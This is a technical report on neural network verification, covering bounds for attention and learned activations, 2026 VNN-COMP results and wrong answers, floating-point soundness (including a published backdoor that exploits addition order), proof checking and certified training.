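Products are hard to bound tightly with planes. Suppose p and q both lie between −1 and 1. A plane that stays below the product pq can be no higher than −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it is also no higher than −1 at the center, where pq = 0. This leaves a gap of at least 1. Halving the range of one factor halves the gap. But each attention score is a dot product, which sums one such product for each entry of the vectors, and the errors accumulate. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026)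 argues that dot products have a large effect on verification results and that the standard planar bounds may be too loose for real-world models.

Softmax is hard to bound tightly because every weight depends on every score. If three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score e^(s_j) lies between 1 and 2, then each weight lies between 1/5 and 1/2. Bounding the weights separately gives a weighted average of at least 0 + 1/5 + 2/5 = 0.6. But no choice of scores produces 0.6, because the weights would not add up to 1.

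Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this step exactly. If all scores but one are fixed, the average either only rises or only falls as the remaining score grows, so the minimum must lie at a corner of the box of scores. There are 2^K corners, but only K + 1 of them need checking. After sorting the tokens by value, the best corner gives the highest possible scores to the first m tokens and the lowest to the rest, for some m. In the example, the four candidates are

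- m = 0: (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1
- m = 1: (0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75
- m = 2: (0 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.8
- m = 3: (0 + 2 + 4)/6 = 1

The exact minimum is therefore 0.75. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention models for handwritten digits. The table shows the share of correctly classified images they certified.

| Task | Radius | CROWN | With exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
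| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains on two digits are large, but with all ten digits most images remain uncertified. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using only the same value coefficients and separate score ranges. A better method would have to use information those ranges leave out, such as how the scores vary together and how they relate to the values.

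Most transformers use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, both computed from the vector itself. If the standard deviation can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 2, the division may magnify an entry tenfold or halve it, and simple bounds have to allow for both. Batch normalization instead uses a mean and standard deviation recorded during training, which are constant once training ends, so the operation is linear.

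The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization for this reason. They are also tiny, with two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances at a radius of 1/255. That proportion is not a certified accuracy, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and left out images that a simpler method could easily verify.

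A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that figure needs further checks before it can be relied on. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out images for which an attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the rest, so the competition could not expose a false proof. ACT was penalized for ten answers elsewhere in the competition.

### Activation functions learned in training

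In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, training shapes the activation functions themselves, typically as smooth curves called splines. Every neuron can have a different function, so a tool cannot come with ready-made bounds for them. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace each curve with straight pieces and keep track of the error:

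1. For each neuron, find the best approximation with two pieces, three pieces and so on, and record the largest error of each.
2. Bound the error of the whole network by a weighted sum of the neurons' errors. A neuron with a strong influence on the output gets a large weight.
3. Given a fixed total number of pieces, distribute them among the neurons so that this sum is as small as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within a weight limit.
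4. Bound the output of the piecewise-linear network with a mixed-integer program that includes the errors.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters. It consistently gave narrower output ranges than assigning the same number of pieces to every neuron, in roughly the same total time. For small networks, preparing the approximation can take much of that time, but a user can reuse it for many queries. They also show how to write any piecewise-linear function as a weighted sum of ReLUs, so other ReLU verifiers could perform the last step.

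### The designer's choices

A designer who wants exact answers can replace the curved functions before training. Hard tanh can replace tanh, and batch normalization can replace layer normalization. Sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, can replace softmax, but the products in attention remain, so verification still requires a quadratic program. How much performance a replacement loses varies widely. In the radio decoder, replacing one component lost about 2 decibels, while replacing another lost at most 0.35. The only way to measure the loss is to train both versions and compare them. The version with the replacement must also be the one deployed.

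If the trained network has to stay as it is, the designer can approximate its activation functions to within a known error. Suppose a piecewise-linear function stays within 0.03 of tanh between −2 and 2. In the running example, the approximate output then differs from y by at most 0.06, so proving that the approximate output never exceeds 1.64 proves that y ≤ 1.7. Leaving out the 0.06 would make the method unsound. In deeper networks, later layers can magnify the errors, so useful bounds may require many pieces, and each piece adds cases to the search.

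The remaining choice is to keep the network and accept an incomplete method, such as linear bounds or GenBaB with a time limit. This is often the best option for tanh and sigmoid, whose linear bounds can be good, and usually the only one for a transformer already in use. The designer should then leave slack in the requirement. If a controller built like the tanh example can tolerate outputs up to 1.6, the specification should state 1.6, which even interval arithmetic can prove with 16 parts, rather than the 1.523 observed in testing.

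## Running the analysis after training: time, scale and wrong answers

Verifiers run after training usually have a time limit. The best public evidence of what they can achieve comes from the yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Seven tools took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen took part in 2026.

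### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, or fewer processors with a GPU. Ten teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a 24 GB GPU.

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which normally had to total six hours or less. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. Its 3,373 instances had a combined limit of 132 hours, an average of 141 seconds each. The limit was 116 seconds for ACAS Xu properties and 20 seconds for those of a small sentence classifier.

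A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, with no bonus for speed. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. A benchmark with 18 instances therefore counted as much toward the final score as one with 1,080.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
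| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650.3 |
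| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. SuperSimple, which solved 46%, is a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if neither bound is good enough. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So the elaborate search methods mostly pay off when the property is true.

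Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the established techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Nobody refuted any of its answers. It also came second in the extended track, which had six less popular benchmarks with 245 instances, all of which α,β-CROWN solved.

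### How selection and tuning affect the figures

The 94% success rate depends on the mix of benchmarks, so a new user may not get the same rate on their own properties. Almost a third of the regular instances come from the sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these. On the rest, its rate was 91%, and SuperSimple's fell to 32%.

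The other benchmarks aren't random samples of practical problems either. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, with 1,006 instances. For its CIFAR-100 benchmark, it removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which makes the benchmark harder than a random selection. For other benchmarks, the proposers adapted the task to what tools can handle. The database benchmark uses one larger network instead of a tree of small ones, because switching between networks was hard to express, and the vision transformers are far smaller than practical ones. These choices raise the success rate on some benchmarks and lower it on others, and their net effect is unknown.

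Tuning improves the competition results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues had teams set their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, so a team could adapt its tool to a benchmark but not to each instance. The NNV team chose a solving strategy for each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team did no such tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition code separately and tells other users to work with the main version. Many benchmarks also return year after year, which gives developers time to improve their tools' results on them. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future rounds include less tuning and benchmarks designed to track progress between years. Totals from different years aren't currently comparable because the set of benchmarks changes.

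Users can estimate their success rate by running the main version of a tool, with default settings, on a few dozen of their own properties.

### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

Most networks in the competition are small. In 17 of the 24 regular benchmarks, every network has fewer than 4 million parameters (weights and biases). The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million, but its benchmark contains only 18 instances. The next table compares network size with the number of instances that two of the tools solved.

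| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

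PyRAT solved most of the VGG16 instances but proved no properties of the smallest network in the table, where its eight answers were all counterexamples. The parameter count largely determines how long each bound calculation takes, but it is a weak predictor of how many calculations a proof needs. That number depends on the input set, the number of unstable neurons and the slack in the property.

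The VGG16 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A change to one pixel can leave nearly every neuron stable, and then one pass may be enough. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds for 15 of the instances and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. These results don't show that tools can verify an arbitrary property of a network with 138 million parameters. The lattice networks are easy because they have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input square directly, and because most of their weights are zero.

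Difficulty isn't even a property of the function that the network computes. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The identity

a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

shows how this is possible. Suppose a stable neuron outputs a value z between 0 and 2. Setting a = z − 1 gives z = 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which replaces the stable neuron with two unstable ones. The property is exactly as true as before, but a verifier now has more cases to consider.

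### Paying again for every property and every retraining

Each property normally requires its own run. ACAS Xu takes 186 runs, and measuring certified accuracy on a standard test set takes 10,000, one for each image. Ladner and colleagues describe an evaluation of 60,000 robustness properties in which 2,994 runs reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. Those unsuccessful runs alone used about 35 days of computing time.

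Retraining starts the bill again, because a proof applies to one set of weights. Take the running example,

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1,

and suppose retraining raises both weights on x1 from 1 to 1.3. The largest output rises from 2 to 2.6, and the proved claim y ≤ 2.5 is now false. With weights of 1.2, the largest output is 2.4 and the claim is still true, but the old proof doesn't show this. The same applies when an engineer compresses a network or rounds its weights to fit a smaller chip.

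If the old proof left some margin, it can sometimes be extended to the new weights. When the weights on x1 change from 1 to 1.2, each pre-activation moves by at most 0.2. ReLU never magnifies a difference, so y moves by at most 0.4. The old proof established y ≤ 2, so the new output is at most 2.4. For weights of 1.3 the same argument gives a bound of 2.6, which is too high, and the engineer has to run the verifier again. In a deep network the differences can grow from layer to layer, and the method works only for small changes to the weights.

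Incremental verification reduces the time spent on related queries about the same network. For example, a user looking for the largest radius at which an image is robust may try 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. Most verifiers discard what they learned after each query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al.) proposes keeping the learned conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out.

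Conflicts learned in one query are valid in only some others. A combination that contains no counterexample in a large box can't contain one in a smaller box inside it, so a conflict learned at radius 0.1 remains valid at 0.05, but one learned at 0.05 may not hold at 0.1. Changing the output condition can also invalidate a conflict. In the running example, no counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 has the first neuron inactive, because y is then at most 2. That conflict doesn't hold for y ≤ 1.9, since the point (1, −1) makes the first neuron inactive and gives y = 2. After retraining, the verifier can't reuse any conflict unless it is proved again for the new weights.

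### Wrong answers in 2026

The organizers judged 1,135 answers incorrect, from eight of the thirteen tools. This total includes invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so it overstates how often a tool claimed to have proved a false property. Agate gave 955 of the incorrect answers, and its developer traced many of these to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such errors are harmless because anyone who runs the network on the reported input will notice them.

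NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. It solved 963 sentence-classifier instances correctly, but the penalties for its wrong answers left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team proposed.

A zero in the "wrong" column doesn't establish that a tool made no mistakes, because the organizers seldom know the true answer. A tool usually loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network, runs an optimizer from the most promising points, and may report a property as proved if it has found no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet they earned credit for 204 proofs. On the benchmark of generated road scenes, SobolBox was credited with one more proof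 than any other tool. NNV and n2v also include methods with only probabilistic guarantees, and the published totals don't separate those answers from real proofs.

The vision transformers are the clearest case. ACT took about a second for each of its unconfirmed proofs, including many for which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. These proofs still set the maximum for the benchmark, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score there to 61.5.

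### Deciding whether a counterexample is real

Even counterexamples can be ambiguous when the output is very close to the limit. In the running example, the claim y ≤ 2.00005 is true because y never exceeds 2, but the point (1, 0) gives y = 2, only 0.00005 below the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating a claim, so one tool could get credit for proving such a claim and another for refuting it.

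In 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked each counterexample by running the network on its input, using a CPU and fixed software versions. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and invalidated any other tool's claim of a proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample couldn't be used to invalidate other tools' answers.

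This compromise leaves some contradictions in the results. On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least one instance, probably because of the tolerance. In a real application, it is sensible to treat the property as failed in such a case, because a system that depends on the fourth decimal place has no safety margin.

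### Why a correct proof can fail on a real computer

Verifiers usually analyze a network as if it computed with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 must be even, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again.

As a result, the order of an addition can change its result. Take the sum

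1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24.

Adding from left to right gives 2. Starting with 2^24 and adding each 1 separately leaves the sum at 2^24, so the final result is 0. Software libraries choose the order to suit the hardware and the number of inputs they process together, and on parallel hardware the order can vary between runs.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this effect into an attack. They added neurons containing similar sums to a digit classifier and connected them so that an unexpected result would make the network give wrong answers. Running in PyTorch on a GPU, one altered network kept the classifier's normal accuracy of 98.11% when it processed images in batches of ten, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

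Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the backdoor that reacts to the number of digits used in the arithmetic. Every configuration also missed one that responds only to a few unusual orders of addition, although none of the eight environments in the experiment triggered it. Four verifiers detected an easier backdoor that the others missed, but the researchers attribute this to luck because the methods don't guarantee detection.

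Such networks need a malicious designer, so the experiment mainly matters to anyone who verifies weights from an untrusted supplier. But verifiers can also be wrong about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a pretrained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier returns wrong results.

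Activation functions can also behave differently in floating-point arithmetic than over the real numbers. The softsign function, z/(1 + |z|), never decreases as z grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases. At z = 16,777,216 the computed value is exactly 1, because 1 + |z| rounds to |z|. At z = 16,777,218 the sum rounds up, and the value is slightly below 1. A proof of monotonicity over the real numbers would be correct, but it would not apply to the 32-bit program.

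### Sound rounding

The usual precaution is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This guarantees that the verifier's range contains the real-number result, but the deployed network's output can still fall outside it. In the sum above, the left-to-right calculation involves no rounding, so outward rounding returns a range that contains only 2, while a device that adds in the other order outputs 0.

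Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed network's output if the device always performs operations in the same order and the verifier copies that order, the precision and the rounding rules. They knew of no verifier with this guarantee for devices whose order varies. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

A cruder bound avoids that search. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n floating-point numbers is at most

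(n − 1)·u·(the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, in the 32-bit format (barring overflow). For the four numbers above, this allows an error of about 6, which covers both 0 and 2. For 784 numbers of size 0.01, it allows an error of less than 0.0004. A verifier could widen each neuron's range by this amount, plus a similar allowance for the multiplications, and carry the wider ranges through the later layers. The bounds get looser, but a network with suspiciously large weights will produce enormous ranges instead of a false proof.

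Tools come with different guarantees. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU, where the claim does not apply. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point soundness for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant.

An engineer can also switch the deployed network to fixed-point arithmetic. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so adding them is exact in any order as long as the result stays within range, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. Another option is to verify the program itself, with tools that analyze C code and follow its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on 912 examples, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. These tools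 scale poorly, so practitioners return to real-number models or settle for testing.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark whose creators know the right answers can also expose bugs that no other tool would reveal. SoundnessBench does this with planted counterexamples. In the 2026 version, which has 60 instances on two networks, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT only 7. PyRAT's result is still acceptable for a cautious user, because it answered "unknown" or ran out of time on the other instances and gave no wrong answers, while NeuralSAT gave eight.

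The SAT ReLU benchmark uses 100 random logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. It encodes each formula as a network with one hidden layer, much as the NP-completeness proof does. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and a second becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A valid counterexample must keep the second output at zero or below, with no tolerance for rounding error. Four tools solved all 100 instances, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

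These tests can reveal bugs in a tool but can't prove that it has none. They also cover few kinds of network. SoundnessBench in 2026 used only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU. ACT adds a check that works on any network. It runs sample inputs through the network and checks whether every value lies within the computed bounds. This catches a bound such as y ≤ 1.9 if the samples include the point (1, 0), but it misses bounds that are wrong only at inputs outside the sample.

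### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can instead save its proof in a file that a much simpler program can check. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the file would contain the two splits from the branch-and-bound search and a short calculation for each of the three leaves. The checker confirms that the leaves cover the whole square and that each calculation follows from the network's weights. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and the check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits.

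The proof file can become very large because it needs an entry for every leaf. If each entry holds 100 numbers of 8 bytes, 1.5 million leaves take up 1.2 gigabytes and a billion leaves take up 800 gigabytes. The drone-stability proof by Zhou and colleagues, with more than a billion subproblems, would be in that range. Clipping may help proof files more than it helps the search, because fewer leaves make a smaller file even when they save little time. However, the file must then also include a justification for each clipped range.

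Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proof files as a longer-term goal for the competition. Vibecheck is a good argument for requiring them. If two people with an AI agent can write a competitive verifier in two months, new verifiers will appear faster than experts can review their code. A small program that checks the proofs would let users rely on the answers without that review. But even a checked proof about real numbers doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, which has to be handled separately.

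### Before accepting a "verified" result

- Ask for the bound as well as the verdict. A proof that y ≤ 2.1 when the limit is 2.5 can absorb rounding errors and small changes to the weights, while a proof that y ≤ 2.4999999 cannot.
- Find out which method produced the answer. Some tools return the same word for a proof, a statistical estimate and an unsuccessful search for violations.
- Record the tool's version, its settings and a checksum of the network file. If the weights change in any way, the result no longer applies until someone has justified it again.
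- Compare the arithmetic in the proof with that of the device: the number format, the library, the hardware and the number of inputs processed together. If they differ, add a rounding allowance.
- Count the timeouts. A report that "all completed runs passed" may leave out the hardest properties, and the user needs a plan for the inputs they cover.
- Run a second tool that shares as little code as possible with the first. SuperSimple builds on the α,β-CROWN team's library and n2v is a successor to NNV, so agreement within either pair is weaker evidence.
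- Give the tool a few false properties of the same network, including some that are only just false. It should never report them as proved.
- Run every reported counterexample on the deployed system, and treat borderline cases as failures.
- If the network comes from a supplier with a reason to cheat, inspect it for unusually large weights and require a proof that covers every order of addition.
- For the few properties on which lives depend, ask for a proof file and check it with a program from someone else.

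## Training a network so that it can be verified

A verifier that runs after training has to work with whatever unstable neurons and loose bounds the training produced. Certified training computes a worst-case bound during training and adjusts the weights to improve it. The resulting network is easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### A worst-case bound in the loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. If m_j is the margin by which the correct label's score beats label j's, the loss on one example is

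loss = ln(1 + the sum of e^(−m_j) over all wrong labels j).

It is close to zero when the correct label wins by wide margins.

A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the box around the example. Finding the highest loss in the box is as hard as exact verification, so training has to use an estimate. An attack gives one that may be too low, called the adversarial loss. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound b_j that holds for the whole box, usually from interval arithmetic:

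verified loss = ln(1 + the sum of e^(−b_j) over all wrong labels j).

It follows that

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

If the verified loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the sum is below 1, so every b_j is positive. This proves that the network is robust at that example.

A variant of the running example shows what this does to a network. Let

y = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

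For every w from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 + 2w. Training that penalizes this bound therefore reduces w. At w = 0.25 the bound is 2.5, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without any splitting. But the network now responds less to x2, and its output at (0, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.25. If the task needed that response, the network has lost accuracy only to make the claim easier to prove, since the true maximum has not changed.

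Starting with the full perturbation radius makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues raised the radius gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data while moving from the ordinary loss toward the verified loss. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods still build on interval bounds.

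### An adjustable mixture

MTL-IBP, one of the methods in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, combines the two estimates:

loss = (1 − α)·(adversarial loss) + α·(verified loss), with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to attacks but leaves them hard to verify. Suppose there are two labels, an attack finds a margin of 1, and the interval bound on the margin is −2. The adversarial loss is then 0.31 and the verified loss is 2.13, so the mixed loss is 0.33 with α = 0.01 and 1.22 with α = 0.5.

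The best weight α depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, and with α of about 0.5 at 8/255. Branch and bound can make up for loose bounds after training when the radius is small, but it is less effective at large radii, so training has to make the bounds tighter.

The mixture that comes closest to the true worst-case loss does not necessarily produce the best network. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* estimated that loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on every margin of 100 held-out images. The mixture that produced the best network overestimated the resulting loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. Developers therefore have to find α by trial and error. Because α is fixed once training starts, a user who wants a different trade-off needs another training run and another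 round of verification.

Another method, SABR, gets a similar effect by computing interval bounds over a smaller box around an adversarial example. The size of this box plays the role of α.

### Why looser bounds can train better

CROWN's bounds are usually worse than intervals for training, even though they are much tighter on most networks. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small digit classifier with five relaxations, at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network across a range of radii.

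| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox (constant bounds for unstable neurons only) | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN for the output, intervals inside | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| Zonotope or Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

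The tighter relaxations could give better results. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images. But training looks for those weights by following gradients, and the last two columns describe properties that make the gradients misleading.

Continuity means that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. Take a neuron h = ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1 and w close to 0. Its smallest output is 0. CROWN sets the slope of its lower line according to which end of the range [w − 1, w + 1] is farther from 0. If w is slightly negative, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the lower bound is w − 1. Raising w from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore drops the bound from 0 to −0.99, even though the gradient at −0.01 is 0. At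 w = 0.1, following the gradient to raise the bound means increasing w, although decreasing w to just below 0 would bring the bound back to 0. Interval arithmetic gives the correct bound, 0, for all these values of w.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on δ, so its bounds contain ratios, which later layers multiply and add. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* gives an upper limit of 18 million on the degree of the polynomials in these ratios. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

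Five relaxations are too few to prove this explanation, particularly as only intervals have both good properties. A more controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues gives it better support. They widened the intervals before every ReLU. Widening them by a constant 1 on each side gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. Smaller widenings that jumped as the weights changed gave tighter bounds, but average certified accuracy was 57.0% with the most frequent jumps and 81.8% with the fewest.

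The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals. The hybrid method CROWN-IBP, which starts with CROWN bounds on the output and gradually switches to intervals, often outperforms intervals alone.

### The price in accuracy and computing time

The 2026 competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows what current methods achieve. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks with seven layers, some of them wider than usual. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. (TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.)

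| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

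At 8/255, the certified network classifies 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its guarantee covers only 35% of images. Few applications could accept that. The leaderboard model that Bunzel describes classifies far more images correctly, even under attack at the same radius, but without proof that it resists every such attack. The loss of accuracy at 2/255 is more reasonable, but the guarantee covers changes a quarter as large.

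The gap is wider for larger images. On ImageNet photos reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the best network in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* had 22.73% standard accuracy and 13.30% certified accuracy at 1/255. An adversarially trained network for full ImageNet reached 57.70% accuracy under attack at 4/255.

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or about 5%. Nearly half of these timeouts came from the wide network at 2/255. The share of images on which a network is truly robust lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the normal network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one, depending on the undecided cases. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower.

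For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of these tasks to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes per task, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33. The minimal baseline, SuperSimple, found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

### How much has certified training improved?

Papers on certified training usually report one network per method, so a method may look better only because its developers tuned it more carefully or preferred a different balance between the two accuracies. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compared each method's Pareto front, the set of settings for which no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. They ran an automatic search of 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark, then verified the most promising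 networks with α,β-CROWN.

Older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, tuning raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy by nearly 6 points over the best published result. Part of the improvement came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the verified loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. Newer methods still did best at small radii. Among them, SABR was generally stronger at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

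At a radius of 8/255, the differences were modest, and all four methods contributed to the combined front. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, was among the best choices for users who prioritize standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test set. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test set. The certificates are still valid, since each one concerns a particular image, but the estimate of how many new images the network will handle is too high. Anyone who relies on a certified accuracy therefore needs to know which images the developers used for tuning.

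### Reducing worst-case violations in a power grid

Certified training also works for properties other than robustness. In a study first released in October 2025, Giraud and colleagues applied it to networks that choose settings for a power grid. Their bound covers every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal demand, whereas an image classifier's bounds cover only small boxes around examples.

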